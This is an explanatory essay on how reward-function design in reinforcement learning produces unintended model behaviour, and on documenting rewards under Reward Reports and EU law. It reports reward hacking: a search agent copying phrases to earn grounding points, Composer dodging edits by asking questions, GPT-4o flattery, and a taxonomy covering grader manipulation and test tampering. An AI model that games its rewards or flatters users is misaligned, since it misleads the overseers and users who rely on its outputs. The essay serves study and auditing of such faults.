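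To find out whether training was responsible, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning. The comparison was between the rewards for outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and the rewards for outputs for the same task that contained neither. Using the same task matters because a request for a fairy tale may invite goblins and also earn high scores for unrelated reasons. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

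The 76.2% figure is a percentage of datasets, so it doesn't show how much the scores differed or in what share of comparisons the output mentioning goblins scored higher. A dataset in which goblins raised the average score by 0.01 points would count as much as one in which they raised it by 1 point. The Deep Feed (2026) misreported the figure, writing that the reward model scored outputs with creature words 76.2% more favourably.

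OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either, so it's unclear how convincing the figure is. It could be 16 of 21 or 160 of 210. If the reward had no bias towards goblins and each dataset's result were a coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would favour goblins about 1.3% of the time. That is unlikely for a single reward signal, but someone who checked 50 signals would have about an even chance of finding at least one result this lopsided by luck. A result of 160 of 210 would effectively rule out chance. OpenAI had another reason to suspect this signal, since the mentions clustered in the Nerdy setting.

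The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or something else about the outputs that contained it. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in general, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Scoring the same answer with and without the creature, as in the one-feature tests of reward models, would have settled this. The distinction hardly matters for explaining the habit, because training makes the whole rewarded output more likely, including any goblins in it.

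Goblins also appeared in ordinary answers, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared with and without the Nerdy prompt during training, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 3% to 9% of Nerdy outputs, they might have risen from 0.04% to 0.12% of the others. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training that strengthens a habit in one setting can also strengthen it in others. An auditor who read that the reward applied to a setting with 2.5% of responses would probably have underestimated its reach.

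Reused outputs may have spread the habit of mentioning goblins further. Developers often train a model on example answers, including some written by earlier models. If a playful answer that mentions a goblin becomes one of these examples, the next model learns to mention goblins more often, and its answers can become examples too. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

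OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

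OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the Nerdy reward had, or whether it was still active while GPT-5.5 was training. The increase in GPT-5.5 could have come from the reward, from the reused outputs, or from both. If the reused outputs were enough to cause it, an auditor could read every reward used to train a new model and still miss the cause, because it would be a reward used to train an earlier model.

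### A search agent with a five-term reward

OpenAI's posts contain no formulas. A much smaller project left a more detailed record, in a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first reward depended only on the answer, and the agent often answered from memory instead of searching. Verma therefore added four terms:

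R = F1 + w₁·grounding − w₂·cost − w₃·redundancy − w₄·invalid actions

F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. Grounding measures how much the answer's words overlap with the passages the agent found. The three penalties discourage making many searches, repeating searches and issuing malformed commands.

At training step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but the share of exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit wasn't the underlying cause.

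Verma attributes the problem to the four added terms, which rewarded the agent whether or not its answer was right. According to the text, the agent learned to search a lot, but the record for step 1,000 shows only about one search per question. The lower count fits the formula better, since every search reduces the reward. An agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the first passage gets a high grounding score and a small penalty, even if the phrase doesn't answer the question.

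The table compares this strategy with a more careful one, using invented figures and leaving out the last two penalties. Grounding has a weight of 0.5, and each search reduces the reward by 0.1. F1 is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Strategy | Chance of being right | Grounding points | Search penalty | Average reward, plain sum | Average reward, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search once and copy a phrase | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.26 |
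| Search three times and combine the results | 40% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.41** |

Under the plain sum, the agent earns more by being right half as often. Verma's repair was a gate that makes the other terms depend on correctness:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(the other four terms), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The multiplier F1·σ(F1) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It works like Liu and colleagues' condition on their length reward, but without a sharp threshold, so a partly correct answer still gets some credit for grounding.

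The gate also switches off the penalties, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent searched once or twenty times. This effect is easy to overlook in the formula. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma recommends keeping penalties for malformed commands and repeated actions active even when the task fails, which the search agent's formula doesn't do. Verma also warns that on very hard tasks, where nearly every answer is wrong, the gate shuts off nearly all of the added reward terms and leaves the model little to learn from.

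The evidence that the plain sum caused the collapse is mixed. When Verma later removed only the gate, the agent did worse and its results declined, but training didn't collapse, so something else must have contributed to the original collapse. A version trained on F1 alone also collapsed, flooding the search tool with calls, so deleting the four added terms would have been the wrong remedy. Verma hadn't finished testing the removal of each term. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the cost term stopped at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy term hadn't started.

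The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of one later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma says the conflict is unresolved. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that revealed the exploit, though the fall could still be real if Verma measured both figures the same way. Verma calculates that confirming a 5-point difference between two versions of a reward takes about 16 training runs of each, which is a lot for a project that used one or a few processors at a time.

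Verma found that normalising each reward before adding them did worse than the gate, because a minor term then counts as much as correctness. This conflicts with the experiments that favoured normalising. Smaller weights on the minor terms would stop them from counting as much as correctness, so the result may be stronger evidence against equal weights than against normalising.

Some faults could be fixed without adding a reward term. The agent kept failing questions that required several searches because it was allowed too few turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

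### Logging every output with its score on each term

A rising total reward doesn't show which term is responsible, so Verma recommends saving a record for every output. The record contains the full text, the searches, a digest of what they returned, the total reward and the score on each term. It also includes whether the output was cut off and which version of the reward code scored it. Verma suggests keeping a sample of the records for large training runs and complete logs for evaluations.

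In the search agent's case, such a log could show grounding rising while F1 stayed flat or fell. Someone could also use it to repeat OpenAI's goblin audit for any other word, by grouping the saved outputs by task, splitting them by whether they contain the word, and comparing the average score on each reward term. Because the log keeps the full text, a developer who changes the reward can rescore old outputs and see which ones gain or lose.

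Verma's training software passed the reward function only the output text and the reference answer, so the code had to work out from the text how often the agent had searched and what it had found. A mistake in that step would affect both the reward and the log in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal it. Someone can check for such mistakes by reading a few of the saved outputs and counting the searches by hand.

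### Errors that no list of terms would show

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on live users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two faults in the reward used in this training. The post dates from around March 2026, when AI Beat discussed it in *the agent learns to dodge* (2026).

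The first fault came from a rule for cleaning data. Composer issues commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that succeeds 20% of the time, an attempt with valid commands averages −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely. Examples with invalid commands received no score, so training did not directly discourage those commands, and they became more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Reading the reward terms alone would not have revealed the fault, because the rule was in the code that prepared the data.

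The second fault involved a reward that depended partly on Composer's edits. The model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged further ones, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues blame a "particular quirk" in the reward function without describing it or giving the new formula, so other developers can't check their own rewards for the same mistake.

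They also argue that reward faults are harder to hide when a model learns from real users, because people trying to get work done will object. This probably holds for broken commands, which stop the work. GPT-4o is a counterexample, since users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the flattering version.

Training can also reward wrong answers to individual problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24, although training had rewarded the model for answering 48. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48, which it finally gave as its answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with wrong labels. Its researchers traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active as the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the rewarded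 answer.

Anthropic discusses the wrong labels in a chapter on the model's welfare, where someone checking for reward errors might not look. It doesn't say there how many labels were wrong or whether it corrected them.

### Which failures get published

All of these faults had visible symptoms. Users complained about ChatGPT's tone, Cursor saw edits decline, Verma measured accuracy on separate questions, and Claude's confusion was visible in its reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes four levels at which a model can exploit a reward. It can exaggerate surface features such as flattery, take shortcuts such as inventing an argument for a correct answer, manipulate the grader, or tamper with tests and tools. Both ChatGPT cases belong to the first level, which ordinary users are most likely to notice, whereas they might never complain about an invented argument that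 ends in the right answer.

A developer can publish an account like the goblin one only after finding the cause. In a later assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic reported that it had searched its training for the origin of one model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. Accounts of a single faulty signal may therefore make such problems look easier to trace than they usually are.

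Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. That could make the selection less arbitrary, but estimating how often added signals cause problems would also require a count of the signals that didn't, which none of these developers gives. That count may be large, since OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new reward signals.

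## Documentation of reward functions and what the law requires

OpenAI published its accounts of flattery and goblins after users had encountered these problems. Some researchers want developers to record from the start what they reward and why. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a standard form for such records. It divides a machine learning task into data, a model and the goal that training optimises. Developers could already describe their data in a "datasheet" and their model in a "model card", but they had no equivalent for the goal.

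### Why a model card is not enough

A model card is a short standard document that reports how well a trained model performs, often separately for different groups of people. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes a well-known card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card compares the program's errors by age, gender and race. Such a card rests on the assumption that a test on one day shows how the system will behave later.

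*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that this assumption fails for systems that change through use or change the world around them. One example is Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps jammed side streets by sending drivers down them. The apps may have predicted traffic well in testing, but the shortcuts stopped being quick once enough drivers took them.

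Mehta and colleagues don't think issuing a new model card with every update would solve this. The cards don't record why designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected from it, or what evidence would count against those expectations. A company can also replace the model behind an unchanged public interface without outsiders noticing. They add that one product may combine many models. In Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, separate programs check whether a message is safe and whether a user is acting in bad faith, and a card for each wouldn't explain what they do together. A reward with many terms has the same problem, since a description of each term leaves out how the terms interact.

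### The template

A Reward Report has 26 headings in six sections.

| Section | What designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward is in use, whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the quantities in the reward, the quantities they monitor but don't reward, known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what explanations the system gives, how people can contest a decision |
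| Implementation | How they built and scaled the reward, how they measure its terms, the algorithm, the data, any engineering tricks |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, how far these predict real behaviour, the standards to meet |
| System maintenance | How often they will review the report, which events trigger an early review, a change log |

The list of quantities that designers monitor but don't reward may be the most useful part of the documentation for an auditor. Because the list includes reasons, an auditor can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight, which they couldn't do from the formula alone.

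Under "reward details", designers explain whether they combined several terms and how they chose the scaling. No heading covers how much each term influences behaviour. Under the closest one, designers are invited to compare the behaviour that different specifications produce, and this comparison could include a run without one of the terms.

Gilbert and colleagues regard the change log as the main difference between their documentation and other kinds. Each entry gives the date of a change and what prompted it, so that later readers can compare what designers expected with what happened.

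### A sample report on freeway traffic

Their most detailed log belongs to a traffic controller. The simulator it uses, Project Flow, is real, but Gilbert and colleagues invented the deployment. The controller recommends acceleration and braking to self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California, to keep the surrounding traffic from bunching into stop-and-go waves. California's transport department, Caltrans, runs it. In simplified notation, the reward at each 0.2-second step is

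r = v\* − |v\* − v| − α · Σ max(h\* − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic and v\* is the target speed of 25 metres per second. hᵢ is the gap in seconds between controlled car i and the car ahead, h\* is 1 second, and α is 0.1.

The sample report explains that the first term, a constant 25 points per step, discourages collisions only because a collision ends the simulated run, as in CARLA's reward. A reader of the formula would probably miss this.

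The balance between the other terms is harder to see. Below the target speed, the first two terms add up to v, the speed. Suppose traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten controlled cars each follow the car ahead at half a second. The gap penalty is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 19.5. The controller would therefore earn a higher reward by letting all ten cars tailgate if this raised the speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. The sample describes the terms in plain words as avoiding collisions, keeping a consistent speed and keeping a steady distance. It contains every number needed for this calculation but doesn't give the exchange rate between the terms.

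| Version and date | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 8 October 2020 | First report, based on simulation only |
| 0.2, 1 January 2021 | Trial on the real road begins, with a review every six weeks |
| 0.3, 14 February 2021 | The simulated stretch of road grows from 500 to 800 metres, because real results fell short of predictions |
| 0.4, 1 April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the controller "throttles" diesel vehicles. Officials start monitoring diesel traffic but leave the reward alone |
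| 0.5, 15 May 2021 | Officials note a clear fall in diesel traffic at the exit |
| 0.6, 12 June 2021 | Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials set up a task force |

Nothing in the reward refers to diesel engines, so someone who read only the formula would have no reason to expect this fault. Officials use the log to connect the complaints in June with the observation in April. They consider restricting diesel vehicles on residential streets or retraining the controller in a simulation that represents such vehicles properly, neither of which adds a reward term.

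The events are fictional, so the sample illustrates how a log could help but doesn't show that real officials would keep or consult one. The sample also has a small inconsistency, since its section on known failures dates the first record of the diesel problem to version 0.3, while the log dates it to version 0.4.

Another sample covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, and uses the site's real history. Its ranking formula is

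0.9 × rank by predicted rating + 0.1 × rank by recent popularity

The designers scaled both ranks from 0 to 1, which makes the weights easy to interpret. Popularity is the number of ratings in the past 10 days. A film that goes from least to most popular gains 0.1, as much as it would gain by moving up one ninth of the ranking by predicted rating. The report records that the popularity term was added in version 4.0 and that the designers kept it because evidence suggested users were more satisfied.

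The sample on BlenderBot 3 is less complete, although Meta's team helped with it. The fields on measurement and engineering tricks are blank, and Meta hadn't said how often it would retrain the model. The sample does contain a warning that users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest model's messages, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks might capture only its best and worst ones. OpenAI later used the same kind of clicks as a reward for GPT-4o.

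### Use since 2022

There is little sign that anyone except its authors has used the template. The project's website, Reward Reports, advertises for interns to help write reports and lists no reports by other teams. Lambert teaches the method in an online course (*Deep RL Course documentation*) and invites the public to document systems that their owners don't. The blank fields in the BlenderBot sample suggest that an outsider is unlikely to be able to complete the whole template.

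The extra work may be one reason. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes a different kind of card, warns that even a well-designed card can fail unless a whole field adopts it. It suggests that a language model draft the factual entries, that people write the entries that need judgement, and that conference reviewers check that each paper includes a card. It considers requiring cards at the review stage the strongest way to enforce their use.

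*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls for medical studies to list every reward component with its scale and timing, all constraints, and the people who helped choose them. When combining outcomes would require a contested trade-off, it recommends showing the range of possible compromises rather than a single weighted total.

### What developers publish about their rewards

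Ordinary model cards don't seem to have a standard section for rewards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and sorted their contents into 11 recurring categories. These include architecture, training data, evaluation metrics and safety evaluation, but not the reward or the training objective.

Research reports on open models tend to give more detail. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes how to train a general language model, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes how to train agents that search for information and write long reports. The table compares both papers with OpenAI's account of the goblins.

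| Question | *Rufus-Air* | *DEEPRUBRIC* | OpenAI on the goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which terms does it name? | A reward model's score and a length penalty | Rubric, format, citation quality and tool use | Only the reward for the Nerdy personality |
| What does it say about weights? | The length penalty is linear | The rubric has the largest weight | Nothing |
| What can others obtain for scoring? | The reward model, an open one from Skywork | The grader's full prompt | Nothing |

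Dated records of changes are harder to find. *Rufus-Air* identifies the released model as iteration 29 of its training run and mentions one failed choice, training on an unfiltered set of prompts, which had damaged other abilities, especially coding. OpenAI gave the month in which it retired the Nerdy personality, but not the period when the reward was active.

Listing a reward's terms in order of importance can still mislead a reader. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric's score is a weighted average of many criteria. Suppose the rubric has a weight of 0.7, split equally among ten criteria, and the other three terms have 0.1 each. Each criterion is then worth 0.07, so the 0.1 for correct formatting counts for more than any single criterion about the content.

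*O-Researcher* (2026) lists rewards for quality, tool use and format but leaves their effect uncertain. A language model judges quality, partly by comprehensiveness. Answers grew steadily longer during training. The report interprets this as a sign that the trained model had learned to give more detail, but it could also mean that the judge gives longer answers higher scores. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) makes such questions easier to investigate by naming its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Anyone with enough computing power can download that model and test whether padding an answer raises its score.

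The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts rubrics, grading prompts, thresholds, normalisation and the method of combining scores as parts of the reward function, and recommends giving them version numbers along with the reward model. This is sensible because a record that covers only the weights would miss a change in normalisation.

### Stated intentions and actual rewards

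OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, about how their models should behave. Lambert describes these as one of the few tools for comparing a model's behaviour with what its designers intended. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, a reader can check whether the developer wanted that refusal or whether it may be a side effect of training.

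Such a document doesn't show what training rewarded. A specification for the Nerdy personality could have asked for playful language, but only training records could show that the reward scored goblins higher. Lambert also notes that outsiders don't know how hard a developer works to make a model follow its specification. Two companies could end up with very different models if one puts great effort into following a mediocre specification and the other neglects an excellent one.

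The two kinds of document overlap when a language model grades outputs against the written principles, as in Constitutional AI, because the principles are then part of the reward. An auditor would still need to know which passages and instructions the grader received and how its grades entered the total reward.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. *Annex IV* of the Act requires this documentation to include the system's optimisation target and "the relevance of the different parameters". Providers must also give reasons for their main design choices and describe relevant changes over the system's life. *Annex XI* uses nearly the same wording on optimisation for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but adds "as applicable".

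Neither annex mentions reward functions. The natural reading surely covers them, because reinforcement learning optimises a model for its reward. But "parameters" could mean the weights on reward terms, other training settings, or the numbers inside the network. Annex XI uses the word in the last sense where it requires the number of parameters. A developer could also argue that a sentence about helpfulness and accuracy describes what a model is optimised for. Mehta and colleagues give an example from China, where companies must file descriptions of their algorithms. Two scholars read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it.

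The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the EU AI Act's application dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* for general-purpose models and from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* for high-risk systems.

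| Obligation | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Annex XI) | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation of stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education (Annex IV) | 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation of high-risk systems built into regulated products (Annex IV) | 2 August 2028 |

Chatbot developers therefore have to document what their models are designed to optimise for, but they don't have to publish the documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on a model receive separate information about its abilities and limits, and the public receives a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to produce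 the technical documentation unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

The accompanying code of practice narrows access further in its transparency chapter, which is reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). The authorities must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, may ask only for strictly necessary items, and must keep the answers confidential. An official could therefore obtain a description of a chatbot's reward, but an independent researcher would have no right to it under Article 53.

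### The Digital Services Act and the fine on X

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters.

Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish numerical weights. The configuration file that X released in August 2026 is more precise than the article requires, but it doesn't replace a plain explanation. Since many readers misunderstood X's weights, the article's emphasis on plain language seems justified. But if a platform wrote only that replies matter more than likes, researchers couldn't calculate anything from that statement.

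On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: X misled users with its paid blue checkmark, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and failed to give researchers the data access that the law requires. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to remedy the other breaches.

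None of these grounds concerned X's ranking formula or its explanation of the main parameters, so the fine does not settle whether X complied with Article 27. The finding on data access still matters for auditing a ranking formula, because researchers need to know what people saw to compare the formula with its results.

### Objections to disclosure

People often complain that documentation is burdensome. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act, describes the Act's compliance burden as "heavier than expected". But it attributes this to late technical standards and the slow creation of national oversight bodies, so it is weak evidence that describing a reward is burdensome. Software can copy the terms and weights from the code, but people need time to write down the reasons and to hold meetings like the traffic controller's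 six-weekly reviews. That effort seems worthwhile for a reward with many terms, because colleagues who don't know why a term is there can't safely change it.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection, since a well-tuned reward may take many expensive training runs to develop. The AI Act protects them by keeping the documentation confidential, but confidential review works only if officials can interpret the documentation and ask good questions. Mehta and colleagues fear that Canada's assessment of government algorithms, which consists largely of yes-or-no questions, may work as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". Developers could instead publish each term's name, purpose and starting date, and disclose its weight only to the authorities. If this had been required, outsiders would have known about the new thumbs signal in GPT-4o when the update appeared.

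The risk of gaming is greatest for recommender systems, although X published its weights. Users have less opportunity to exploit a chatbot's training reward. However, language models learn from public text, so a later model could learn what its graders favour from a published description of a reward, as researchers deliberately trained a model to do in the auditing game. Developers could reduce this risk by removing such descriptions from their training data.

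Documents also go out of date. Cursor can release a new model every five hours, so a report revised every six weeks would soon be wrong. *Reward Engine* (2026) partly addresses this for rewards made of written criteria by storing each version with its parent version, the criteria that changed, the reason for choosing it, and a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Reviews are tied to that hash, so an approval doesn't carry over when someone edits the reward. Verma similarly logs a version number with every output. These methods can establish which reward was in use at any moment, but not what it did to people outside the system. In the traffic controller's log, that information comes from Caltrans and the residents of Emeryville.
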